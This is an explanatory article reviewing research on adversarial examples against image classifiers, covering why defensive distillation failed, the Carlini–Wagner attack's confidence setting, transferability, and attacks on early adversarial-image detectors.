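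The paper argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because an attacker who knew about it had no clear way to adapt. It acknowledged that other attacks might succeed where JSMA had failed. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) tested the fast gradient sign method on MNIST. The attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% with distillation at a temperature of 100.

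### Why the older attacks failed

Training pushes the network's probabilities towards the labels. Distillation at a temperature of 100 divides each logit by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$. Step 4 then removes the division, so the softmax receives the enlarged logits.

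The effect on the probabilities is extreme:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Probabilities | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Logits multiplied by 100 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Probabilities | almost exactly 1 | $5 \times 10^{-131}$ | $2 \times 10^{-174}$ |

The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $10^{-45}$, so these probabilities round to 1, 0 and 0. The gradients vanish too. With the ordinary logits, a small increase in the dog logit raises the probability of "dog" by about 0.044 times that increase, but with the enlarged logits the change rounds to zero. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the label is still "cat" and the boundary between cat and dog hasn't moved.

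The original argument for smoothness had assumed fixed logits. In practice they grew roughly in proportion to $T$, which cancelled the benefit.

The defence's own results showed signs of this. At $T = 100$, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network, but they had computed the gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision below about $10^{-38}$. They also measured the network's confidence, counting wrong answers as zero, and got an average of 81.06% at $T = 20$. The network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence when it was right must have been about 99.6%.

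L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because they had almost no gradient to follow. JSMA has two versions. The published attack uses the logits, but the defence's designers told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the probabilities when attacking distilled networks. That version fails because the gradients vanish.

The logit version avoids this problem but also fails. JSMA looks for pixels that raise the target's logit while lowering the total of the others. Suppose a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15. If the other logits stay the same, JSMA rejects the pixel because the total for the non-target classes has gone up, even though the least likely class may still have no chance of winning. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by enlarging the logits. But distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another,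 because multiplying them all by 100 would leave JSMA's ranking of the pixels unchanged.

The fast gradient sign method fails at first because the gradients are zero. Carlini and Wagner brought the gradients back by dividing the logits by $T$, but distillation still resisted the attack, and they couldn't explain why.

### A repaired JSMA

The first attack to break defensive distillation was a modified JSMA, which Carlini and Wagner described in a short note from July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They used the gradients of the probabilities but divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax. They also simplified the rule for scoring pixels and picked one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which cut the computation by a factor of hundreds.

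The repaired attack reached its chosen target on 96.4% of images against an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. On an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels, so the defended network looked slightly easier to fool. Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

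*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) says researchers considered the CW attack the first to defeat defensive distillation. The repaired JSMA came out a month before the CW attack. The paper argues that simpler, earlier attacks can also defeat the defense.

### The CW attack on distilled networks

The CW attack needed no changes, because its margin loss uses the logits and compares the target's logit only with the largest other logit. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the true class led by 2 logits, and the lead fell by 4 per unit of distance. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes these numbers 200 and 400, so the lead still reaches zero at a distance of 0.5. The smallest $c$ that reaches the boundary drops from 0.25 to 0.0025, but the attack already searches for $c$.

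The older L-BFGS attack also worked once Carlini and Wagner replaced its loss function with their own, so the choice of loss mattered more here than the rest of the new attack.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence at $T = 100$, the temperature that had given the best protection, and attacked it under all three distances. The attacks succeeded on every image. The table compares the average change needed to reach a random target on the distilled network with the change needed on an ordinary network.

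| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This fits the MNIST results, where distillation increased the changes needed to fool the network by 12% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ changes grew by about 80%, which is more than the paper's wording suggests. They were still tiny, since an $L_\infty$ change of 0.023 is about six brightness levels out of 255. With the easiest target, the $L_2$ attack needed a change of 0.36 on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, less than half of what DeepFool had needed on the undefended one.

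The clearest evidence comes from varying the temperature. If distillation moved the boundaries away from the images, the attack should have needed larger changes at higher temperatures. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, just as in the original tests. But the average distance that the $L_2$ attack needed had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature, so raising the temperature had not made the network more robust.

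They also broke the defence a second way, with high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended network.

### Gradient masking

Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain it with a thought experiment in which an undefended classifier is changed to return only the most likely label, without probabilities. The attacker no longer has a gradient to follow, but every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it.

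The attacker can work around the missing gradient by training a substitute, a separate network that imitates the defended one, and attacking that. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced this method in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles* (2016), where they still suggested distillation as a possible defence against it. Goodfellow and Papernot credit a later version of that paper with the term "gradient masking". They write that distillation masks gradients by accident, as does adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. An attack that uses only the returned labels doesn't need gradients, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that one such attack also broke distillation.

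A network can reach this state without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers for images of votes and found zero gradients in two of the architectures. The trained models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, again because of the limited precision of the arithmetic. A modified loss overcame the problem.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that a designer who sees an attack fail should find out why. JSMA had failed for what they called "superficial reasons" in their July note, and a few changes fixed it.

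### The designers' reply

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could now evade the defence. They blamed gradient masking and proposed a new version that kept the temperature at 1 throughout.

The new version gives the network an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. The designers run the teacher 20 times on each training image, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measure how much its logits vary. The more they vary, the more of the image's soft label goes to the outlier class, with the rest going to the correct class. The second network learns from these labels, with an added penalty meant to protect it against very small changes.

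On MNIST, the new network assigned many fast gradient and JSMA examples to either the right class or the outlier class, as long as the $L_2$ change was below 4. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded when $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5. The new network classified 97.28% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and flagged fewer than 1% as outliers.

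Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the new network with examples made on substitute models. These worked about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that the network wasn't just hiding its gradients. If it had been, they should have worked much better than direct attacks. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and it covered only MNIST.

### What the break did for the attack's reputation

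OpenAI's post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Papernot co-wrote, named defensive distillation and adversarial training as the only two methods that had provided a significant defence. It added that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both. Breaking distillation didn't require more computing power, since the repaired JSMA needed less than the original.

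The CW attack had succeeded on every image, while older attacks had almost always failed, so Carlini and Wagner argued that it should become a benchmark. They asked designers to test new defences against the $L_2$ attack and to check that high-confidence examples from an undefended network don't also fool the defended one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that testing against iterative optimisation attacks, including the CW attack, had become standard practice. They also found a new group of defences that appeared to withstand those attacks, many by masking their gradients.

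## What does the confidence setting change?

Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$, the constant in the margin loss that they had otherwise left at zero, to make adversarial examples on an ordinary network that also fooled a distilled one. The "high-confidence attack" is the $L_2$ attack with $\kappa$ above zero and the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

The margin loss stops falling once the target class leads the runner-up by $\kappa$ logits, which means a tie at $\kappa = 0$ and a lead of 5 logits at $\kappa = 5$. Because the softmax is exponential, a lead of $\kappa$ logits makes the target $e^\kappa$ times as probable as the runner-up, or about 148 times at $\kappa = 5$. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner called examples made at zero "low-confidence" and those made at larger values "high-confidence", but gave no cutoff between the two.

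### What a larger lead costs

Take the one-dimensional classifier from earlier, where the true class leads by 2 logits and the lead falls by 4 for every unit of distance $d$. The attack now minimises

$$d^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 4d,\ -\kappa)$$

The attack has to remove the true class's lead of 2 and then build a lead of $\kappa$ for the target, so the required distance is $(2 + \kappa)/4$.

| $\kappa$ | Target's probability relative to the runner-up | Lowest possible target probability with ten classes | Distance |
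|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 45% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 148 times | 94.3% | 1.75 |
| 6 | 403 times | 97.8% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 490 million times | over 99.99999% | 5.5 |

Each extra logit adds 0.25 to the distance, however little it raises the probability. Between $\kappa = 6$ and $\kappa = 20$, the probability can rise by at most 2.2 percentage points, while the distance nearly triples.

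The constant $c$ must also grow with $\kappa$. Before the cut-off, the objective is lowest at $d = 2c$, so $c$ must be at least $(2 + \kappa)/8$ to reach the full lead, which is 0.25 at $\kappa = 0$ and 1 at $\kappa = 6$. With $\kappa = 6$ and $c = 0.5$, the search would stop at a distance of 1.0, where the target leads by only 2. Carlini's released program accepts an image only if the target leads by the full $\kappa$, so it rejects this one and tries a larger $c$, even though the label has changed.

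Real networks follow this arithmetic only roughly. The target's logit rises almost linearly on the way to the boundary, but the slope may change beyond it. The runner-up can also change, for example from "cat" to "fox" once the attack has lowered the logit for "cat". A pixel that has reached full white can't contribute any more, so the attack has to use less effective pixels, and some leads may be impossible to reach.

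On MNIST, higher confidence required considerably larger changes to the images. The closest adversarial examples for an undefended network in the 2017 paper had an average $L_2$ distance of 2.05. Examples that also fooled a separately trained network 98% of the time averaged 5.1, though the paper doesn't give the $\kappa$ used for that figure. It describes 3.81 as the distance at which people begin to notice something wrong with an MNIST image, so the changes in these examples were probably visible.

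### Why a larger lead should survive

An attack that stops at the boundary is easy to undo. If a blur removes half of the attacker's change in the one-dimensional example, the $\kappa = 0$ image moves from 0.5 back to 0.25, where the true class leads again by 1 logit. The $\kappa = 6$ image moves from 2.0 back to 1.0, where the target still leads by 2.

Changing the network has a similar effect. If a second network has its boundary at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the $\kappa = 0$ image doesn't fool it, but any image made with $\kappa$ above 1.6 does. This assumes the two boundaries lie in the same direction from the original image. If they don't, a longer step may not bring the image any closer to the second network's boundary.

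Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a general version of this. Suppose something changes a network's logits, and write $\Delta$ for the list of changes. If the winning logit falls by $a$ and a rival rises by $b$, the lead shrinks by $a + b$, which is never more than $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. The label can therefore flip only if

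$$\text{lead} \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

If a blur changes the logits by a vector of length 3, for example, it can't overturn a lead above 4.24. An image made with $\kappa = 5$ will therefore keep its classification after the blur, while one made with $\kappa = 0$ might not. The proof uses only the logits before and after the change, so it also applies when the "after" logits come from a different network with the same classes. But the logits of two networks may differ by far more than 3, and the inequality doesn't limit how large $\Delta$ can be.

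Carlini and Wagner tried blurring the images by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. The blur undid 80% of their low-confidence examples on MNIST. They had to make the changes three times as large to keep the wrong label after blurring.

### The 2016 transfer test

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one the attacker made it on. Carlini and Wagner expected stronger misclassification on the first network to make transfer more likely. To test this, they trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training images, attacked one with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40, and ran the resulting examples through the other. They counted both targeted transfer, where the second network returns the same wrong digit, and untargeted transfer, where it returns any wrong digit.

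The transfer rate rose roughly linearly from $\kappa = 0$ to $\kappa = 20$ and then levelled off near 100%. When Carlini and Wagner replaced the second network with one distilled at a temperature of 100, the examples still transferred, but the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

The need for a higher $\kappa$ could mean that distillation gave some protection, which would fit the slightly larger changes that the direct attack needed on distilled MNIST networks. The distilled network's enlarged logits can't be the reason, because the attack measures $\kappa$ on the ordinary network and the distilled one only has to return a wrong label. The amount of protection is hard to judge because Carlini and Wagner didn't report how far the images had moved at each $\kappa$. The 100% transfer at $\kappa = 40$ would be less impressive if it required plainly visible changes.

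### Equal values, unequal confidence

$\kappa$ is measured in logits, and networks differ in how large their logits are. Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same number doesn't move its boundaries, but it changes what a given $\kappa$ demands. In the one-dimensional example:

| Logits multiplied by | True class's lead | Fall per unit of distance | Distance at $\kappa = 0$ | Distance at $\kappa = 6$ |
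|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.515 |

The bottom row resembles a network distilled at a temperature of 100. An attacker who used $\kappa = 6$ on it would get images barely past the boundary, and would need $\kappa = 600$ to move them as far as $\kappa = 6$ does on the ordinary network. The scale makes no difference at $\kappa = 0$, the setting Carlini and Wagner use for their main comparisons.

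A $\kappa$ of 20 can be extreme on one network and ordinary on another, because the scale of the logits differs. On Carlini and Wagner's undistilled network, the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average. The top class's lead can't exceed that sum, so $\kappa = 20$ would require a lead more than three times the average. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a detector, picked $\kappa$ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29 to give its adversarial images about the same spread of confidence as its natural ones. Dividing $\kappa$ by a network's average lead on natural images would remove the effect of scale and make results easier to compare.

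In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They used nine attacks to make adversarial examples on their own networks, then measured each example's lead on the network it came from, in logits and in probabilities. The lead in probabilities predicted success against the services (p = 0.002), but the lead in logits did not (p = 0.303).

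Mao and colleagues call the probability lead "scaling-insensitive", which is too strong. Doubling logits of 5, 2 and 1 doubles the logit lead from 3 to 6, and it also raises the probability lead from 0.89 to 0.99, though the probability lead can't go above 1. The correlation also doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because they found that examples with larger $L_2$ changes transferred much better, and larger changes tend to raise confidence too.

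They then varied $\kappa$ in the CW attack itself. For one of their networks, raising it from 60 to 200 didn't improve transfer to Amazon's service, and the attack produced fewer examples because it often ran out of steps before reaching the required lead. They concluded that $\kappa$ isn't a good tool for increasing transfer. But a comparison between 60 and 200 can't establish this, because the 2016 curve had already flattened at 20. A lead of 60 logits also puts the target's probability so close to 1 that a higher $\kappa$ can barely increase it.

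### Later measurements of transfer

Outside MNIST, the gains from a higher $\kappa$ have varied a good deal. *TREND* (2020) found that CW examples made at $\kappa = 0$ transferred poorly because the attack tailors such small changes to one network. Examples made at $\kappa = 30$ transferred better but had larger $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet classifiers, reports only a slight gain from raising $\kappa$. The CW attack still transferred worse than iterative gradient sign and failed more often on the network it was attacking.

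That last effect limits how much raising $\kappa$ can help. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the distillation test with 9,000 MNIST examples at each value of $\kappa$, using the CW attack and a new attack that has the same confidence setting. Transfer peaked at $\kappa = 50$. Beyond that, it fell for random targets and the hardest targets because the attack had difficulty reaching the required lead even on the undefended network. The 2016 curves end at 40, so they don't show this decline.

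Other attacks can also use a confidence setting. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) adds a required lead to several, including iterative gradient sign, and uses them on networks that detect whether an image has been resized or filtered. A larger lead usually improved transfer between these networks. For one pair trained to detect resizing, it reduced transfer, which can happen when the second network's boundary lies in a different direction.

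High-confidence examples also get past defences that only adjust the model near the decision boundary. *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) proposed a defence of this kind, but high-$\kappa$ examples made on a substitute network still broke it, so its designers added a detector to catch them.

### When confidence gives the attack away

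A detector only has to recognize the attack, not undo it, and an image pushed far past the boundary may cause unusual activity inside the network. *SafetyNet* (2017) reports that adversarial examples misclassified with high confidence produced more abnormal activity and were easier to detect than low-confidence ones. To catch the latter, the SafetyNet detector also rejected images that the classifier labeled with low confidence.

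Kalita and Singh's experiments show both sides of the trade-off. They attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a version of iterative gradient sign that starts from a random point. PGD keeps increasing the network's error within a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, so confidence in the wrong label can keep rising with no set cut-off. They compared two scores for telling clean images from attacked ones. The first is the softmax probability of the winning class. The second is a consistency score, which is high if the label and its probability change little under six mild edits such as blur, noise and a 2° rotation. The figures give the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

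| Largest change to a pixel, in brightness levels | Softmax probability | Consistency under mild edits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.829 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.726 |

With changes of up to 8 levels, the model was more confident on the attacked image than on the clean one in about 98% of pairs. A detector that flags low confidence would do worse than chance, but one that flags unusually high confidence would separate the two groups almost perfectly. The attacked images still kept their labels less reliably than clean ones under the mild edits. Since their leads were generally larger, the edits must have moved their logits further. A large lead therefore doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example will keep its label, though it does seem to help, because the consistency score became less useful as the attack grew stronger.

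*Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021) found the same link between the size of the change and confidence, and used it for detection. The network had low confidence in the wrong label after attacks that make very small changes, and high confidence after PGD.

Unlike PGD, the CW attack lets the attacker choose how far the wrong class's logit leads, by setting $\kappa$. An attacker can match $\kappa$ to the confidence of natural images rather than making it as large as possible. *ML-LOO* did this with values from 1 to 29, and three earlier detectors failed on the resulting mixture of adversarial examples.

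An adversarial image that matches the confidence of clean images may still be detectable in other ways. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) combines a confidence test with a density test, which checks whether the network's internal response to an image resembles its responses to training images of the same class. An adapted CW attack with $\kappa = 0$ passed the density test but failed the confidence test. With $\kappa$ raised to 5, none of its images passed the density test. These results cover only two values of $\kappa$ and one loss, so an attack with a value in between or a better loss might have passed both tests.

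Smaller changes can make adversarial examples harder to detect. In *FlowPure* (2025), a detector trained on PGD examples separated them almost perfectly from clean images on CIFAR-10. Scores for CW examples overlapped more with those of clean images, even when the detector was trained on CW examples, probably because the changes were smaller.

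## How did the first ten detectors fare against it?

Between August 2016 and April 2017, researchers proposed ten schemes for detecting or filtering out adversarial images, in seven papers. Carlini and Wagner attacked all ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which they released as a draft in May 2017 and published that November. Every scheme failed against an attacker who knew how it worked, though two required much larger changes to MNIST images.

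### Three tests

Each test corresponds to one of the three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker runs the unmodified CW attack on the classifier alone. The perfect-knowledge attacker runs an adaptive attack whose loss also covers the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker makes high-confidence examples on a substitute model and tries to transfer them.

Adversarial examples need larger perturbations to transfer between networks even when there is no detector. Carlini and Wagner therefore used transfer between two undefended networks as the control for transfer between two defended ones.

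Carlini and Wagner required their adaptive attacks to make the detector do no better than random guessing, so that a defender willing to reject half of all natural images would still catch only half of the adversarial ones. This standard is demanding because a real defender would want a false positive rate well below 1%, and a real attacker might settle for getting past the detector occasionally.

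The experiments used MNIST, where the undefended classifier was 99.4% accurate, and CIFAR-10, where it was 91.5% accurate. Without a detector, the average $L_2$ distance to an adversarial example was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner left out ImageNet because it is easier to attack than either, and they expected any scheme that failed on the smaller images to fail there too. This extrapolation is reasonable but untested, and one of the seven papers had reported results only on ImageNet.

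### Detectors trained on adversarial examples

Three of the ten schemes used the most direct method of building a detector, which is to make many adversarial examples and train a network to recognise them.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs, so a digit classifier has eleven classes instead of ten. Papernot and McDaniel, who had designed defensive distillation, were among the co-authors. On MNIST, the extra class caught more than 99% of fast gradient sign examples and 84% of JSMA examples. But detection depended heavily on the attack used in training. A network trained only on fast gradient sign examples caught fewer than 10% of JSMA examples.

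In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) used a separate network to classify each image as clean or adversarial. They reported accuracy of about 99% or more on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They also found that a detector trained on CIFAR-10 images with adversarial changes of size 0.03 caught 99.97% of new attacks at that size but only 0.3% at size 0.01.

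Gong and colleagues also tried to fool the detector itself by applying a gradient attack to images that were already adversarial, but it still flagged every one. It also flagged almost all clean images after the same attack. They saw no problem in this because they wanted to block adversarial images. But it suggests that the gradient attack made any image look more adversarial to the detector, in which case the test couldn't show whether a better attack would fool it.

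Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to an inner layer of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, against any attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

Metzen and colleagues went further than the other two groups in attacking their own work. Their "dynamic adversary" takes iterative gradient sign steps that combine two directions, one that fools the classifier and one that fools the detector, with a weight $\sigma$ on the second. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. They then trained a new detector against this attack, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every $\sigma$ they tried. So the weakness of the original detector was already public when Carlini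 and Wagner began.

### The unmodified attack on trained detectors

Carlini and Wagner couldn't get the source code for the extra-class defence, so they rebuilt it and confirmed the published results. They then trained the extra-class network and the separate detector on CW examples from MNIST. The extra-class network caught 98.5% of new examples from the unmodified attack, and the separate detector caught 98%. Raising the attack's confidence didn't help, since detectors trained on low-confidence examples also caught high-confidence ones.

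The inner-layer detector did much worse. It caught 99% of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples on CIFAR-10, but after retraining on CW examples it caught at most 81% of them, with a false positive rate of 28%. Carlini and Wagner tried larger detectors, other layers, extra regularisation and several detectors at once, and none helped much. They don't give results for the hardened version that Metzen and colleagues had trained against their own adaptive attack.

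### The combined function G

Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier and a separate detector together by merging them into one function with $N + 1$ outputs, where $N$ is the number of ordinary classes. $Z_F$ denotes the classifier's logits, and $Z_D$ denotes the detector's single logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image.

The first $N$ outputs of the merged function, $G$, are the classifier's own logits. The extra output multiplies the largest of those logits by one plus the detector's logit:

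$$G(x)_{N+1} = \left(1 + Z_D(x)\right)\, \max_{k \leq N} Z_F(x)_k$$

The extra output is the score for "adversarial". If $Z_D$ is positive, the multiplier is above 1, so this score is higher than the score of every ordinary class. If $Z_D$ is negative, the multiplier is below 1, and the label is the ordinary class with the highest score. $G$ therefore returns the attacker's target only if the classifier returns the target and the detector does not flag the image.

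Take the cat, dog and fox classifier again, with "dog" as the target:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Detector's logit | Score for "adversarial" | Label from $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −5 | cat |
| After an attack on the classifier alone | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 10.5 | adversarial |
| After an attack on $G$ | 3.3 | 3.6 | 1 | −0.1 | 3.24 | dog |

In the middle row, the classifier already returns "dog", but the margin loss computed on $G$ is 10.5 − 3.5 = 7. The attack continues until the detector's logit falls below zero. The only new code it needs is $G$, which replaces the classifier's logits.

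The margin loss compares the target's output only with the highest of the other outputs. While the detector flags the image, that highest output is "adversarial", so the search changes the image to get past the detector. Once the image passes, the search changes it to raise the target above whichever other animal has the highest output. The attack of Metzen and colleagues instead kept the relative weights of fooling the classifier and fooling the detector fixed throughout the search.

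The confidence setting $\kappa$ also applies to $G$. When the target's logit is the highest among the ordinary classes, it exceeds the "adversarial" logit by $-Z_D$ times its own value. With a dog logit of 10 and $\kappa = 5$, the detector's logit must fall to −0.5 or lower, so a high-confidence example on $G$ also passes the detector by a margin.

Carlini and Wagner made $G$ mostly linear so that its slope would be steady enough for a single $c$ to work. The formula assumes that the highest ordinary logit is positive. If it were −1 and the detector's logit were 2, the score for "adversarial" would be −3, and $G$ would classify a flagged image as clean. An attacker can avoid this by adding the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the classifier's probabilities.

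The adaptive attack worked against all three trained detectors. On MNIST, it succeeded on every image against both the extra-class network and the separate detector. The extra-class network already had $N + 1$ outputs, so the attack didn't need $G$. The average distance rose from 2.05 to 2.26 for the extra-class network and 2.31 for the separate detector. For the inner-layer detector on CIFAR-10, it rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the images still looked the same as the originals.

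Attackers without the detector's parameters did almost as well. High-confidence examples transferred between two MNIST networks with the extra class 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3. The same success rate between undefended networks required an average distance of 5.1. For the inner-layer detector, even low-confidence examples transferred to a second detector 84% of the time when the attacker knew the classifier. High-confidence examples transferred 98% of the time, with changes that were 28% larger.

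Carlini and Wagner judged trained detectors the least effective of the approaches they studied. Such a detector is another neural network, and they saw no reason it should be harder to fool than the classifier.

### Principal components and the border of MNIST

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies, called components, and ranks them from most variation to least. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it has 784 components. The top-ranked components describe the broad shapes of digits, and the lowest-ranked ones describe patterns that rarely occur.

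In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the low-ranked components. Their detector divides each component by its usual spread in natural images (whitening), then measures the variance of the components from the 700th onwards. On MNIST, this perfectly separated clean images from fast gradient sign and iterative examples. Every fast gradient sign image was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

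Carlini and Wagner traced this large gap to how MNIST was put together. Each digit sits in the middle of its image, so the top two rows of pixels and the two columns on each side are completely black 99.9% of the time. The last 74 components consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training images, which is rounding error. Attacks often change border pixels because nothing in the loss discourages it. If natural images vary along a component by only $10^{-10}$, whitening turns a change of 0.01 into one of 100 million.

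The detector had therefore learned that natural digits have black borders, so an attacker can evade it by leaving the border unchanged. In the slides for their talk, Carlini and Wagner conclude that researchers should separate the artefacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, where the borders are ordinary parts of the photograph, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and CW examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported good detection there too, with a 92.8% chance that a random iterative example scored higher than a random clean image. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Carlini and Wagner used a different attack and measured the average size of each component without whitening.

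Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried their own adaptive attack, which added penalties that rise without limit as an image's variance approaches one standard deviation from the clean average. The search found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, it probably failed because of the search method, not the detector's strength, since changing a border pixel by one brightness level would push the variance far outside the permitted range. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by changing images only along the first $k$ components, which leaves the variance of the later components unchanged.

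Another of the ten schemes is based on that restriction. In 2017, Arjun Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Prateek Mittal proposed discarding the low-ranked components and training a classifier on the rest. If adversarial examples depended on the discarded components, attackers would then need to make much larger changes.

Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers on MNIST, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The one that kept 25 was almost three times as robust as the undefended version, which kept all 784. But these classifiers were simple fully connected networks, because PCA destroys the arrangement of pixels that convolutional networks rely on. An ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to fool than any of them.

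To separate the effect of PCA from that of the architecture, they also tested a variant that converts the reduced data back into an image and gives it to a convolutional network. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original images, so adversarial examples evidently don't depend on the low-ranked components.

In the last of the PCA schemes, from 2016, Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied PCA to the output of each convolutional layer and trained a simple linear detector on each. An image has to pass every detector in turn to be accepted. On ImageNet the first detector caught 80% of L-BFGS examples with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner trained it on CW examples instead and got 62% true positives at 37% false positives on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10.

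The draft reports that the full series of detectors rejected over 92% of natural MNIST images and caught 8% of adversarial ones. This is puzzling because, if any one detector can reject an image, a series that rejects nearly all natural images should catch most adversarial ones too. The 8% may instead be the share of adversarial images that got through. Either way, the scheme is useless because it rejects nearly all natural images.

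### Comparing distributions

Two schemes assume that adversarial images come from a different distribution than natural ones and that a statistical test can distinguish them.

Grosse and colleagues proposed a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) alongside the extra class. It measures how different two sets of images are by searching for a function whose average differs as much as possible between them. To judge whether the difference is real, the defender mixes the two sets, splits the mixture at random into two halves, measures the difference between the halves, and repeats this many times. A real difference should be larger than nearly all of those from the random splits.

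The defender needs a batch of suspicious images to use this test, and it can't identify which of them are adversarial. Carlini and Wagner said this setting may favour the defender too much to be practical. With 50 fast gradient sign examples or 100 JSMA examples from MNIST, the test had given the right answer every time. Grosse and colleagues argued that no attacker could evade such a test if it had enough samples, because adversarial examples necessarily differ from the training data.

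The unmodified CW attack defeated the statistical test. The test found no significant difference between natural and adversarial images with 100 adversarial images on MNIST, or even with 10,000 on CIFAR-10, the entire test set. The theoretical argument may still hold for some larger number, but no defender could wait to collect that many adversarial images. The test compares raw pixel values, which the CW attack changes very little. In a revision later in 2017, Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, and added that such attacks take more computation.

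The other statistical scheme, kernel density estimation, works on single images. Reuben Feinman and colleagues introduced it in 2017. It compares the values in the classifier's last hidden layer with those for training images of the same class:

$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden layer, $X_t$ is the set of training images with the label that the classifier gave $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An image that resembles many training images of its class gets a high score, and the detector rejects images with low scores. (The formula in the draft lacks the minus sign, without which the most distant images would score highest.)

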